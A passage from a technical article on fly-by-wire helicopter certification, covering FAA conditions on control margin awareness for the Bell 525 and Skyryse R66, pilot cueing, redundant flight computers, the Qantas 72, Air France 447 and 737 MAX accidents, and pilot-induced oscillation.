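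### What a stick position used to show

With mechanical controls, the pilot can judge the remaining control margin without an instrument, by how far the stick is from its stop. A series actuator adjusts the rotor without moving the stick, but the adjustment is too small to mislead the pilot much.

The same controls give a poorer indication of other limits. A high collective lever suggests high torque, but *A Comparison of Active Sidestick and Conventional Inceptors* notes that high loads on a helicopter's control linkages may cause only a subtle change in vibration, even in steady flight.

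With fly-by-wire, the position of the stick or pedal shows what the pilot has requested, and no longer what the rotor is doing to deliver it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tail rotor's pitch runs from 0 at full right pedal to 100 at full left pedal, and that holding the nose straight in a hover takes 65 in still air and 90 in a strong crosswind. In that crosswind, a pilot with mechanical pedals has the left pedal nearly on its stop and can feel that the limit is near. In a fly-by-wire helicopter with heading hold, the computer sets the pitch to 90 while the pilot's controls stay centred.

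If the pilot now requests a right turn, it starts easily because it needs less tail-rotor pitch. Stopping the turn takes more pitch than holding the nose straight, perhaps 105, but the actuator can give only 100. The helicopter keeps turning for longer than the pilot expects, although the controls have behaved normally until then.

The mismatch also works the other way. When the Skyryse R66's stick is fully forward, the rotor may still have plenty of travel left. A pilot trained on mechanical controls could mistake the stop for the limit of the helicopter's control power.

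### One sentence for two helicopters

In October 2018 the FAA issued a special condition on control margin awareness for the Bell 525, separate from the one on envelope protection. The system must make the crew "suitably aware" whenever the primary controls are near the limit of their authority. The condition defines "suitable" as "an appropriate balance between nuisance and necessary operation". The FAA received no comments on the proposal and adopted it unchanged.

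The FAA proposed the same sentence and definition for the Skyryse R66 on 28 August 2026, changing only the number of the underlying rule. AVweb gave 13 October as the deadline for comments. By early December there was no sign of a final version, and no comments had attracted public notice.

Skyryse will probably have to do more than Bell to meet the same wording. Bell's 525 keeps a cyclic, a collective and pedals, and carries a crew of two. Skyryse replaces all three controls in the R66 with one stick, and the R66 is approved for a single pilot flying by sight. That pilot has no second crew member to watch a display, should be looking outside, and can't get clues about the state of the tail rotor from the position of pedals.

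The FAA had used the phrase about nuisance before either helicopter programme, in a 2006 condition for the Airbus A380, but with a narrower trigger. It required an indication only when control surfaces came so close to their limits, "without being commanded by the crew", that safe flight required a specific action. Boeing asked the FAA to exclude deflections commanded by the autopilot as well. The FAA refused, because an autopilot can use up the control travel without any input from the pilot.

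The helicopter conditions contain neither restriction. They apply "whenever" the controls approach their limits, even when the pilot commanded the manoeuvre. They therefore cover the right turn in the example above, which the A380 wording might exclude because the pilot commanded it. But they also cover every brisk manoeuvre that briefly uses most of the control travel and needs no warning.

Since 2024, large aeroplanes have had a general rule on alerting pilots to control limits, instead of individual conditions. The FAA's *Control Systems* (2024), which explains how to comply, accepts natural or artificial stick forces, the movement of the cockpit controls, a light or a position indicator, provided the applicant shows that the cue works. It also says that control authority can run out before a control reaches the end of its travel. A helicopter's tail rotor, for example, might stall in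 thin air before its actuator reaches the stop, and a gauge of actuator travel would then show a margin that the pilot can't use. The guidance doesn't bind helicopter makers, but they could reasonably borrow from it.

Under the FAA's April 2026 proposal for the R66, the pilot may get a display of the commanded positions of the primary flight controls, which would help show how much margin is left. The FAA promises this display in the proposal's explanatory text, but the requirement itself lists only functions, controls, indications, alerts and the current mode, so Skyryse could argue that it doesn't need such a display.

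### What would count as a balance

Neither helicopter condition gives a threshold or a test. For aeroplanes, the FAA accepts analysis, simulation, flight tests or a combination of these, as agreed with the applicant. It wants nuisance alerts kept to a minimum but doesn't specify how many are too many.

In a hypothetical aircraft, a warning comes on when 10 percent of the control travel remains. Deliberate, harmless inputs trigger it five times per flight hour, while a dangerous shortage of control travel occurs once every 500 flight hours. The pilot therefore gets 2,500 needless warnings for each one that matters, and will have stopped paying attention to them long before the shortage occurs.

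Suppose the engineers delay the warning until the margin has stayed below 10 percent for half a second, and this removes 95 percent of the needless warnings. The pilot still gets 125 needless warnings for each useful one. If a gust uses up the last 10 percent in one second, the delay also halves the time the pilot has to respond. Raising the threshold to 15 percent restores that half second, but more harmless inputs then trigger the warning.

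A convincing test would need two sets of flights. In the first, pilots would do ordinary work, such as quick stops and turns in the hover, and the testers would count the warnings the pilots thought pointless. In the second, the margin would really run out, for example in a crosswind at high weight and altitude while the pilot was busy with the radio, and the testers would record whether the pilot reacted in time. The second set should be flown mostly in a simulator, by pilots who have not read the test plan and do not know what is coming.

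The samples would also have to be larger than is usual in this field. If 20 out of 20 surprised pilots reacted in time, the true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent at 95 percent confidence. An applicant and the FAA could agree on a different test, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a balance was "appropriate" without some count of both misses and nuisances.

### Cues for the hand, the eye and the ear

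An active inceptor is a stick or lever with motors that change how it feels during flight. Its main cue for a limit is the soft stop, a step in force at the position where the limit lies. On the collective stick that Whalley and colleagues tested, the force rose by 4.5 pounds within half a degree of movement, then by another 2.25 pounds for each further degree. Moving the stick four degrees past the stop, or 8 percent of its travel, therefore took about 13.5 pounds more than usual, which a pilot would not apply by accident but could apply in an emergency.

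A soft stop takes little attention because the pilot feels it through the control used to make the correction. But it depends on predicting the limit accurately. A misplaced stop either discourages the pilot from using power that is safely available or lets the aircraft exceed the limit. Several cues may also act on the same stick and conflict. For example, a torque cue might resist an upward pull while a terrain cue prompts one. Vastola (2021) designed a module to filter simultaneous and conflicting cues in a helicopter simulator.

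A soft stop for torque suits a collective lever that sets blade pitch directly, but a soft stop for control margin is harder to use on a stick that commands an attitude or a speed. The same stick position may use 40 percent of the actuator's travel in calm air and 90 percent in a gust, so the stop would have to move with every gust. Motors could instead move the stick to show the actuator's position, but the stick's position could then no longer show what the pilot had requested.

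A simpler device, the stick shaker, vibrates the stick near a limit, but the pilot still has to work out which limit it is and which way to move the stick. *US-German Joint In-flight and Simulator Evaluation of Collective Tactile Cueing* (2020) compared a shaker with a soft stop for torque limits, using five pilots in a research Black Hawk and four in a simulator. The shaker attached to a stick, whereas the soft stop needed an active inceptor, so an operator of older helicopters might well accept the shaker's vaguer cue.

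Many helicopters have a first-limit indicator, which combines torque, gas temperature and engine speed on one scale and shows whichever is closest to its limit. The pilot doesn't have to compare three gauges. The indicator has no alarm, so it can't give false ones, but the pilot has to look at it. At 60 knots, a helicopter travels about 31 metres during a one-second glance. A head-up display lets the pilot keep looking outside, although its symbols can still draw attention away from a wire or a tree.

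Voice warnings reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere. They take about a second to speak, compete with the radio and can deliver only one message at a time. Lights are quick and cheap but easily missed in sunshine or outside the pilot's view. Both are usually either on or off, so the threshold problem above affects them most. A false voice warning is more irritating than a false light.

### What pilots did with tactile cues

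Whalley and colleagues ran two trials in NASA's large motion simulator, one with conventional controls and one with short active sidesticks. Nine pilots from NASA, the US Army and industry flew more than 1,600 runs in a simulated Black Hawk. Their tasks were to climb quickly from behind cover and stop, to accelerate and decelerate, and to turn as hard as the limits allowed. They flew each task with no added cues, with head-up cues, with tactile cues, and with both.

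The cues covered torque, retreating-blade stall and rotor mast bending. The longer a pilot stayed between 80 and 90 percent torque, the lower the torque limit fell. As it fell, the soft stop moved down and the pilot's hand followed it.

With tactile cues, the pilots exceeded the limits less and gave better handling ratings. Results were best when tactile and head-up cues were combined. The researchers deliberately set the limits low so that pilots would reach them often. The trials therefore show that the cues help at a limit, but not how many exceedances they would prevent in a year of normal flying. The 1,600 runs are also not independent results, because only nine pilots flew them, about 180 each on average, and had plenty of time to get used to the cues.

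In the quick climb without tactile cues, however, the pilots were worse at avoiding excess torque with the short sidestick than with the conventional lever. Adding the cues removed the difference. Pilots may therefore rely more on the cues with a small stick, and a pilot who loses them in flight may be worse off than one who never had them.

*Haptic Torque-Protection für Hubschrauber* (Müllhäuser, 2025) describes the longer German programme. Its first version flew in 2011 and worked rather badly. A better model of how torque responds to the lever fixed that, and the system flew successfully in 2012. Three studies followed, with 22 pilots in all, in a simulator and a fly-by-wire research helicopter. The pilots made take-offs that needed nearly all the available power, with and without the cue.

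With the cue, pilots kept to the torque limit more precisely and used more of the power below it. The second result matters because a cue would also reduce exceedances if it only made pilots timid. Workload fell sharply when the pilots were flying at the limit. They used less than 30 newtons (about 7 pounds) of force, and all of them found the system useful. Eye tracking showed that their attention clearly shifted from the instruments to the outside world. Müllhäuser (2025) writes in *Pilot's Eyes-Out Capability with a Haptic Torque Protection During Helicopter Takeoff* that researchers had often assumed this shift but had not verified it.

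Together with the three-pilot Sikorsky trial described earlier, this is decent evidence that a soft stop helps with torque. It is weaker evidence for the FAA's two conditions, because none of these experiments tested whether a pilot would notice that the tail rotor had nearly run out of travel.

### When pilots stop watching

The same eye-tracking result may also point to a risk. Pilots who trust the feel of the lever look at the torque gauge less, which is the purpose of the cue. If the cue fails without an alert, they may still not check the gauge. A hard limit could further weaken the habit of checking it, because the pilot never faces consequences for ignoring the gauge.

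Regulators are concerned about pilots losing skill. A 2013 FAA rule added training for airline pilots in manual handling, recovery from stalls and upsets, and monitoring. The FAA's draft *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines and charter operators train pilots in manual flying as well as in managing automation. Neither document measures how much skill pilots lose or how quickly, and neither would apply to a private owner flying a converted R66.

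Friesen argues that automation's unintended effects are worse in helicopters than in airliners, partly because helicopter pilots so often have to fly hands-on. Friesen also concludes from simulator experiments with displays that support which gives pilots information rather than decisions raises their workload but leaves them better able to cope with the unexpected. A margin indicator is closer to that kind of support than a hard limit is. But the experiments compared kinds of display and didn't test whether pilots' skills faded over months.

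One argument for simplified aircraft is that pilots shouldn't need the old skill of managing rotor speed themselves. Few turbine helicopter pilots miss adjusting the throttle with every movement of the collective, because a governor does it better. If the computer reliably keeps the rotor within its limits, a pilot who watches the rotor-speed gauge has less attention for traffic and wires. Training pilots to do a task the computer does also leaves less time for teaching them to judge weather.

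That is a good reply while the protection works. If it fails, the pilot has to monitor the limits and stay within them unaided, perhaps for the first time outside training. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 300 hours a year would meet it about once in 333 years, too rarely to learn from experience. But a fleet of 1,000 such helicopters, each flying 300 hours a year, would produce three cases a year, nearly all involving a pilot who had never seen one before. More reliable protection would make these failures rarer, but it would not prepare pilots to handle them.

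Under the A380 condition, the aircraft needs no stall warning while its protection prevents stalls, but it must have one if that protection fails. The FAA accepts up to one failure per 1,000 hours in the overspeed protection system if the aircraft alerts the pilots, the manual includes instructions to slow down, and the aircraft doesn't take off again with the system not working. Slowing down restores the margin and takes little skill.

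A helicopter pilot can't rely on slowing down, because that eventually leads to the hover, where the aircraft needs more power and is hardest to fly by hand. It would help if the pilot used the same margin cues, such as a soft stop or an indicator, on every flight, even when the protection made them seem unnecessary. The cues would then at least be familiar if the protection failed. They would also have to keep working after the failure, which they may not do if they use the same sensors and computers as the protection.

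## What happens when sensors or computers fail

If the computer stops in a helicopter without control rods, the pilot may be unable to move the rotor. A computer that keeps running on a false measurement can be just as dangerous, because it makes the wrong correction with its full authority. Designers guard against both failures with redundancy, in which several sensors and computers do the same job and the system compares their results.

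### Lanes, votes and monitors

A lane is one complete set of equipment for a job. With two lanes, a disagreement shows that something is wrong, but if one reads 270 knots and the other 60, it doesn't show which is right. A third lane allows a vote, which for measurements usually means taking the median, or middle value. If the third lane reads 272 knots, the median is 270, whereas the average would be 201. A monitor can then reject any lane that stays too far from the median for too long.

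The Airbus A330 applies the same idea to its computers, as described in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), a report by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB. The aircraft has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the orders for every control surface. In each computer, a command channel does the calculation and a monitor channel, with its own processor, memory and power supply, repeats it. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops performing that function and another computer takes over.

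Identical computers can contain the same mistake, so Airbus used different hardware and software for the primary and secondary computers. Different teams also wrote the programs for the command and monitor channels, though both worked from the same specification. The computers are installed in separate places, so damage in one place is unlikely to disable them all.

Suppose that each of three lanes fails once in 10,000 hours, so the chance of failure in a one-hour flight is p = 10⁻⁴. A voting system loses its majority when two lanes fail. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about

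3p² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or 3 in 100 million. That is still 30 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. If each lane can reliably detect its own faults, one healthy lane is enough, and the chance of losing all three falls to p³, or one in a trillion.

Now suppose that 1 percent of lane failures come from a cause that disables all three lanes together, such as a software error. The chance of that is

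0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the usual limit. Self-checking doesn't reduce it, and neither does a fourth lane of the same kind. To meet the limit with these lanes alone, Airbus or Bell would have to show that no more than one lane failure in 100,000 is shared, which would take an impossible amount of testing. A backup of a different design is more practical. If it doesn't share the fault and fails to take over only once in a thousand times, the total falls to one in a billion.

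These calculations work for parts that wear out, but not for design errors. FAA guidance from 1988, which the ATSB quotes, states that it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. Regulators instead set standards for how manufacturers develop the software, which a later section covers.

Several sensors can also be wrong at the same time without any of them being broken. The A330 and A340 have one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the nose and two close together on the right. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and outvoted the left-hand one, which was correct. Airbus rewrote the logic to deal with this, but the new version contained a flaw that nobody noticed for more than 15 years.

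### Qantas 72

The new logic used the average of the left-hand sensor and one right-hand sensor. If either reading strayed too far from the median of all three, the computer ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, the computer rejected the faulty source for the rest of the flight. After 1.2 seconds, the computer used the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on a stored value, so the computer had to accept a new one.

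A false reading could therefore get through if it lasted less than a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. This happened on 7 October 2008 to Qantas flight 72, an A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units, which process the sensor readings, had begun sending brief false values marked as valid. It gave the angle of attack as 50.6 degrees when the true value was about 2.3. The average of the two was about 26 degrees, which the computer treated as an imminent stall.

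Stall protection moved the elevator 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, which counters pitch-up at high speed, added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks. Passengers and crew who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airfield.

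Having several computers didn't help, because all the primary computers used the same logic. The monitor channel in the first computer detected a disagreement only because its clock sampled the false readings at a slightly different moment. Control then passed to other computers with the same flaw. During the second event, repeated faults of this kind pushed the system into a lower control law without stall protection. The elevator then moved about 6 degrees instead of 10, so losing the protection made the second pitch-down gentler.

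Airbus had foreseen a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and its safety assessment classed this as hazardous. The analysts identified only one cause, two air data units being wrong at once, and put the chance of it below one in a billion per flight hour. That estimate may have been sound, but it did not cover the case they missed, in which a single unit produced several false readings.

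ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a summary of the investigation, concluded that the flaw was within the permitted rate for a hazardous failure, since it had caused one upset in 28 million flight hours. That is weak evidence of compliance, because even if the true rate were one in six million hours, which would exceed the limit, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one upset in that time. Airbus had also set itself a stricter target of one in a billion hours.

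The classification is easier to defend. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only after the high reading had lasted two seconds, and by then the computer would have rejected the faulty unit. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. Airbus has since redesigned the logic, and according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), false data from any one unit can't affect it.

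### What the pilot gets back

Designers usually program a flight computer to switch to a simpler control law that needs less data when its data are unreliable. In the A330's normal law, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate, within the hard limits described earlier.

In alternate law, the first step down, a stall warning replaces the protection against stalling, but the limit on load factor remains. The stick still commands load factor in pitch. In the version called alternate 2, however, moving the stick sideways directly sets the positions of the roll surfaces, so the pilot must stop each roll by hand, while pitch still needs little correction. In direct law, the lowest of the three, the stick sets the position of every surface and no protections remain.

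A fly-by-wire helicopter could step down through the response types described earlier. Losing the ground speed measurement would rule out translational rate command, and losing attitude as well might leave only rate command or a direct link to the actuators. The simpler modes may be fairly easy to fly in clear air, but pilots need the most help in cloud or blown dust, and each step down removes some of that help.

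The step down also tends to come when conditions are already difficult. The ice, turbulence or electrical fault that disabled the sensors is often still there, and the autopilot may disconnect at the same time. A pilot who has been monitoring the autopilot must then suddenly take the controls, work out what has failed and adjust to an aircraft that responds differently to the stick. Several alarms may be sounding, and the aircraft may already be close to a limit.

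### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, near the top of its flight envelope. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three independent airspeed systems, but all three were exposed to the same ice. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) records that the speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to alternate law.

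The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying made large sideways stick movements to stop the aircraft rolling and pulled the nose up. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

The energy for a climb that steep at high altitude has to come mostly from the aircraft's speed. An aircraft at 461 knots that gained 3,000 feet entirely by trading speed for height would lose about 80 knots. The captain's airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds at the start of the emergency, but the A330 climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed, and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

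The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds, and the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, reappeared and displayed a command to climb. The co-pilot may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since pilots can mistake the shaking in a stall for the effects of excessive speed.

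The stall warning then became misleading. Its designers had made it switch off when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work properly. In the stall, the measured speeds fell that low and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, the co-pilot responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again.

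In normal law, the A330 would not have stalled even with the stick held fully back. The BEA thinks the co-pilot may not have realised that this protection was gone, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. The screen showed "PROT LOST" without specifying which protections were gone. The danger wasn't clear from the stick either, because in alternate law the A330 could slow to a stall without the pilot pulling back.

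Like the two Air France co-pilots, crews in 17 similar events had found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many doubted the stall warning. In training, the Air France co-pilots had experienced stalls only at low altitude and when they expected them. After the loss of airspeed data, small corrections in roll and hardly any in pitch would have been enough to keep the aircraft nearly level.

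Leaving stall protection on might not have been safer, even though Air France 447's angle-of-attack sensors were still working when its airspeed readings failed. On the A330, the angle that triggers the stall warning depends on speed. If the computer has no valid speed, it uses the larger angle that applies to slow flight, so in a fast cruise the warning comes late. A protection that relied on the same data could also act too late, or act on a false reading as it did on Qantas 72. Designers who remove protection at the first sign of bad data avoid such false activations, but they rely on pilots to prevent a stall like Air France 447's.

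### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to The Independent, Boeing said MCAS was there so that the aircraft "feels and flies like other 737s". It was not full envelope protection, and it did not limit what the pilots could command with the control column.

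Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's review (2021) are MCAS's use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and a reset that let MCAS issue repeated commands. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that had not been properly calibrated, according to the Indonesian investigation (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

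Because the system could activate repeatedly, it could move the stabiliser much further than the limit on a single activation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each activation moves the stabiliser 2 degrees nose-down and the pilot undoes only 1.5 degrees before the next. After four of these cycles the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position, and after eight, 4 degrees. The pilot pulls on the column to compensate, but the column moves only the elevator, the smaller surface at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevator can't counter it.

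Boeing's safety analysis had classed a false activation as major, two classes below catastrophic, which gives a designer much less reason to add a second sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this assumption proved wrong and, together with the repeated activations, did not fit the rating. Unlike the analysts for the Qantas aircraft, who had classed the effect reasonably but missed a cause, Boeing got the class itself wrong, so a more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have fixed its analysis.

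In November 2020 the FAA required changes before the aircraft could fly again. Aviation Today (2020) quotes its order, under which MCAS may act only once each time it senses a high angle of attack, and may not move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control pitch with the column alone. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS now switches off if the two sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is enough because the 737 can fly without it. A helicopter with no control rods can't switch off its flight control system in the same way.

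### What the FAA requires of the Bell 525

Paragraph (f) of the FAA's 2018 condition on envelope protection covers any single failure of the protection that Bell can't show to be extremely improbable. After such a failure, the helicopter must be able to keep flying and land safely, and the pilot must be able to counter the first effects without exceptional skill or strength. A fault that made the stick useless for 1.8 seconds, as on the Qantas flight, would make these requirements hard to meet.

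The helicopter must also remain controllable within a "practical flight envelope" given in its flight manual. This may be smaller than the normal envelope, so Bell could, for example, set a lower maximum speed after a failure. Within this envelope, the helicopter must still meet the ordinary rules on control and manoeuvring. A pilot must be able to fly it on instruments for a prolonged period without exceptional skill. It must also stay controllable after any further failure that is not extremely improbable.

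These requirements are sensible, but the A330 in the Air France accident might have met most of them. Flying it after the airspeed readings were lost did not take exceptional skill or strength. The crew's difficulty was understanding what had failed, and paragraph (f) doesn't specify how the pilot is to learn that a protection has been lost.

In 2022, the FAA issued a separate condition covering the fly-by-wire system as a whole. Bell must show by analysis and tests that the 525 can continue flying and land safely after any failure and after any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable. It must show the same for a jam in any control position that occurs in flight, unless it can show that the jam is extremely improbable or can be relieved. Failures with a probability between about one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 per hour must have no more than minor effects.

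The wording on failures other than jams is unclear. Combinations of failures are exempt if they are extremely improbable, but the line covering "any failure" has no such exemption. Taken literally, it would require the helicopter to survive even an extremely improbable fault that stopped every computer. The FAA seems not to have intended this, because it says it changed the text to match a general safety rule based on probability.

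The FAA adapted the requirement from its rule for large aeroplanes, and the European regulator, EASA, called that "overly ambitious for rotorcraft". The objection has some basis. An airliner has several surfaces that can roll it, so if one jams, others may still work. A conventional main rotor has a single swashplate, the tilting plate that passes the actuators' movements to the blades, so Bell would have to relieve a jam or prove it extremely improbable. The FAA kept jams in the condition, and it is hard to see why passengers should accept a higher risk because the part has no substitute.

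The two regulators also disagreed about the pre-flight control check. In a helicopter with mechanical controls, the pilot moves the stick and pedals before flight to feel whether anything is blocked. AIN's *FAA Special Condition Suggests Bell 525 Nears Certification* explains that this doesn't work on the 525 because nothing mechanical connects the cockpit controls to the rotor. EASA asked why the pilot's check should be dropped. The FAA replied that it still required proof of full control authority before flight, but that Bell could provide it through a combination of design, analysis, built-in tests and limited pilot checks.

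Fly-by-wire has fewer mechanical parts that can jam, but it is more prone to latent faults, which stay hidden until something else fails. Suppose a backup lane fails silently once in 10,000 hours. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 5 percent chance that it has already failed when the pilot needs it. If an automatic test checks it before every two-hour flight, the chance is about one in 10,000. Without frequent tests, the aircraft may not actually have the redundancy calculated earlier.

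### When a fault changes the strength required

In its 2016 condition for the 525, the FAA adjusts the usual structural safety factor of 1.5 for flight after a system failure. It starts from the chance of finding the helicopter in the failed state:

Q = T × P

where P is the probability of the failure per hour and T is the average time in hours that the helicopter then spends in that state. The higher Q is, the larger the safety factor the structure needs.

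For example, suppose a system that reduces the loads on the rotor has a one in 100,000 chance of failing per hour. If the computer alerts the pilot and the helicopter lands an hour later, Q is one in 100,000. If nobody notices the failure until an inspection held every 200 hours, the helicopter flies with it for an average of 100 hours, and Q rises to one in 1,000. A good alert can therefore save structural weight. But if the failure happens more than once in 1,000 flight hours, the full factor of 1.5 applies, however quickly the crew finds out.

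Bell must also calculate the loads at the moment of failure, starting from level flight and including a realistic pilot response. The MAX crashes showed that engineers' assumptions about how pilots will respond can matter a great deal.

This condition is more specific about alerts than paragraph (f). The system must alert the crew in flight if a failure leaves a safety factor below 1.25 or too little margin against flutter. The FAA notes that older control systems either worked or didn't, and the crew could easily tell which. A fly-by-wire system can lose some of its authority or protection without any obvious sign. The rule covers only failures that affect the structure, so it would not necessarily cover the loss of a bank limit.

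### How much authority protection should have

The 2016 condition also lets Bell rely on the protection in its structural analysis. If the helicopter's design prevents it from exceeding the normal load limits, Bell doesn't have to examine how the system behaves beyond them. The structure's safety then depends partly on the protection. The FAA wants faults in the fly-by-wire system to cause no more structural failures than faults in traditional controls do, so the protection has to be nearly as reliable as the structure.

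It is harder to stop envelope protection from acting when it shouldn't than to make sure it acts when it should. Suppose that, without protection, pilots would break a helicopter's rotor once in 100,000 flight hours. If the protection fails on one in 10,000 of those occasions, there is one accident per billion flight hours. That failure rate is acceptable because pilots rarely need the protection. But the protection runs throughout every flight, so it could act on false data at any time. If a false action at full authority would destroy the helicopter, it must happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

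If the protection could use only 10 percent of the control travel, like the series actuators described earlier, a false activation would be easier to survive. But if preventing a dangerous pushover took 30 percent, the protection couldn't prevent one while the pilot kept pushing.

Designers can also limit when or how often protection acts. The A330's stall protection waits two seconds near the ground, and the revised MCAS acts once per event. A two-second delay may be too long for a helicopter. Skyryse's automatic response to low G must raise the nose almost immediately to be useful, so a false low-G reading could raise the nose in normal flight.

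## When pilot and control laws amplify each other's movements

An aircraft can become uncontrollable even when every sensor, computer and actuator is working. The pilot sees the aircraft move and moves the stick, the control law converts the stick movement into an actuator command, the aircraft responds, and the pilot reacts again. Each step adds delay. If the total delay is long enough, the pilot's correction takes effect after the aircraft has already swung the other way, and pushes it further in that direction.

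### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose the stick commands a roll rate, and the pilot requests 3 degrees per second for every degree of unwanted bank. Call this number K, and let τ be the total delay in seconds, including the pilot's reaction time. The bank angle settles only if

K < π/(2τ)

With a delay of 0.4 seconds the limit is 3.9, so a wobble dies out. If filters, a slow actuator or rotor lag raise the delay to 0.6 seconds, the limit falls to 2.6, and the same pilot corrections produce a growing oscillation with a period of a little over two seconds. The delay is about a quarter of that period, and the aircraft adds another quarter because its bank angle lags behind its roll rate.

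Letting go of the stick or correcting more gently would usually stop the oscillation, but a pilot close to the ground tends to correct harder, which raises K. Model following doesn't remove the problem, because the pilot still reacts to what the aircraft does. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, though many prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the pilot isn't necessarily at fault. *Handling actuator magnitude and rate saturation in uncertain over-actuated systems* (2020) lists three common triggers: forceful pilot corrections, actuators that reach their maximum speed, and changes of control mode.

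### When the actuator can't keep up

Imagine that the control law asks an actuator to move back and forth once a second, by 10 percent of its travel to each side. The commanded position is 10 sin(2πt), so the commanded speed peaks at

2π × 1 × 10 ≈ 63 percent of travel per second

If the actuator's maximum rate is only 50, it falls behind in the middle of each swing and catches up near the end. On average it lags by about 6 degrees of a cycle, or 17 milliseconds, which slightly reduces the loop's stability margin.

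If the command doubles to 20 percent each way, the actuator runs at full speed all the time and is still heading the wrong way when the command reverses. For a maximum speed R, a frequency f and a commanded movement A, the lag is then

arccos(R/(4fA)) = arccos(50/80) ≈ 51 degrees

or 0.14 seconds. Doubling the movement has made the lag more than eight times as long. In the bank-angle example, that much extra delay would lower the limit on K from 3.9 to 2.9, just below the pilot's 3. The actuator also delivers only about half the commanded movement, which offsets part of the effect. But a pilot who finds the aircraft sluggish tends to push harder, and the lag grows again.

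Tests with gentle stick movements can therefore miss the danger. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (2017) looked for oscillations that small disturbances don't set off, using a model of the X-15 rocket plane with a rate-limited actuator. The model represented the pilot by a gain, a delay and terms for anticipation and sluggishness. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) cites work by engineers on Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter on a remedy called phase compensation. It makes the actuator reverse as soon as the command reverses, instead of first catching up with the old command.

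### When the cockpit shakes the pilot's arm

A pilot can also amplify an oscillation involuntarily, when vibration travels through the seat to the pilot's arm and moves the stick. *Impact of Design and Operational Parameters on Helicopter Vertical Bounce* (Muscarello, Zanoni and Quaranta, 2023) puts these "pilot-assisted" oscillations at roughly 2 to 8 Hz (cycles per second), too fast for the pilot to cancel deliberately.

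The collective lever is the control most prone to this feedback, because moving it changes the rotor's lift almost at once. When the helicopter jolts upward, the pilot's arm lags slightly behind, so the lever drops relative to the seat and lift falls. This would reduce the motion if it happened immediately, but the arm and the rotor both respond late, so at some frequencies the change in lift reinforces the next jolt. Cyclic movements are usually less dangerous, because they tilt the helicopter rather than lift it and the rotor smooths out most of the fast ones.

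Muscarello and colleagues modelled a 12-tonne helicopter and a 4.1-tonne one. The heavier helicopter's blades flap up and down together at a natural frequency of 3.5 Hz, close to that of a pilot's arm on the lever. The lighter one's blades do so at 5.8 Hz. Both helicopters damped the motion well without a pilot, but the heavier one became unstable in the hover with a typical pilot holding the lever.

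Simple remedies helped in the model, including balancing the lever about its pivot, giving the pilot an armrest, and using the trim mechanism to hold the lever in place. The risk varies with the pilot's build and muscle tension, so a helicopter may behave well for one pilot and badly for another. The model covers hovering and ground contact but not fast forward flight, where Bell encountered the problem.

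### The Bell 525 prototype

On 6 July 2016 a Bell 525 prototype broke up over Texas, killing both test pilots. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the test they were flying used software to cut the power of both engines to what a single engine could deliver. The pilot was to wait about a second and then lower the collective so that the rotor could regain speed.

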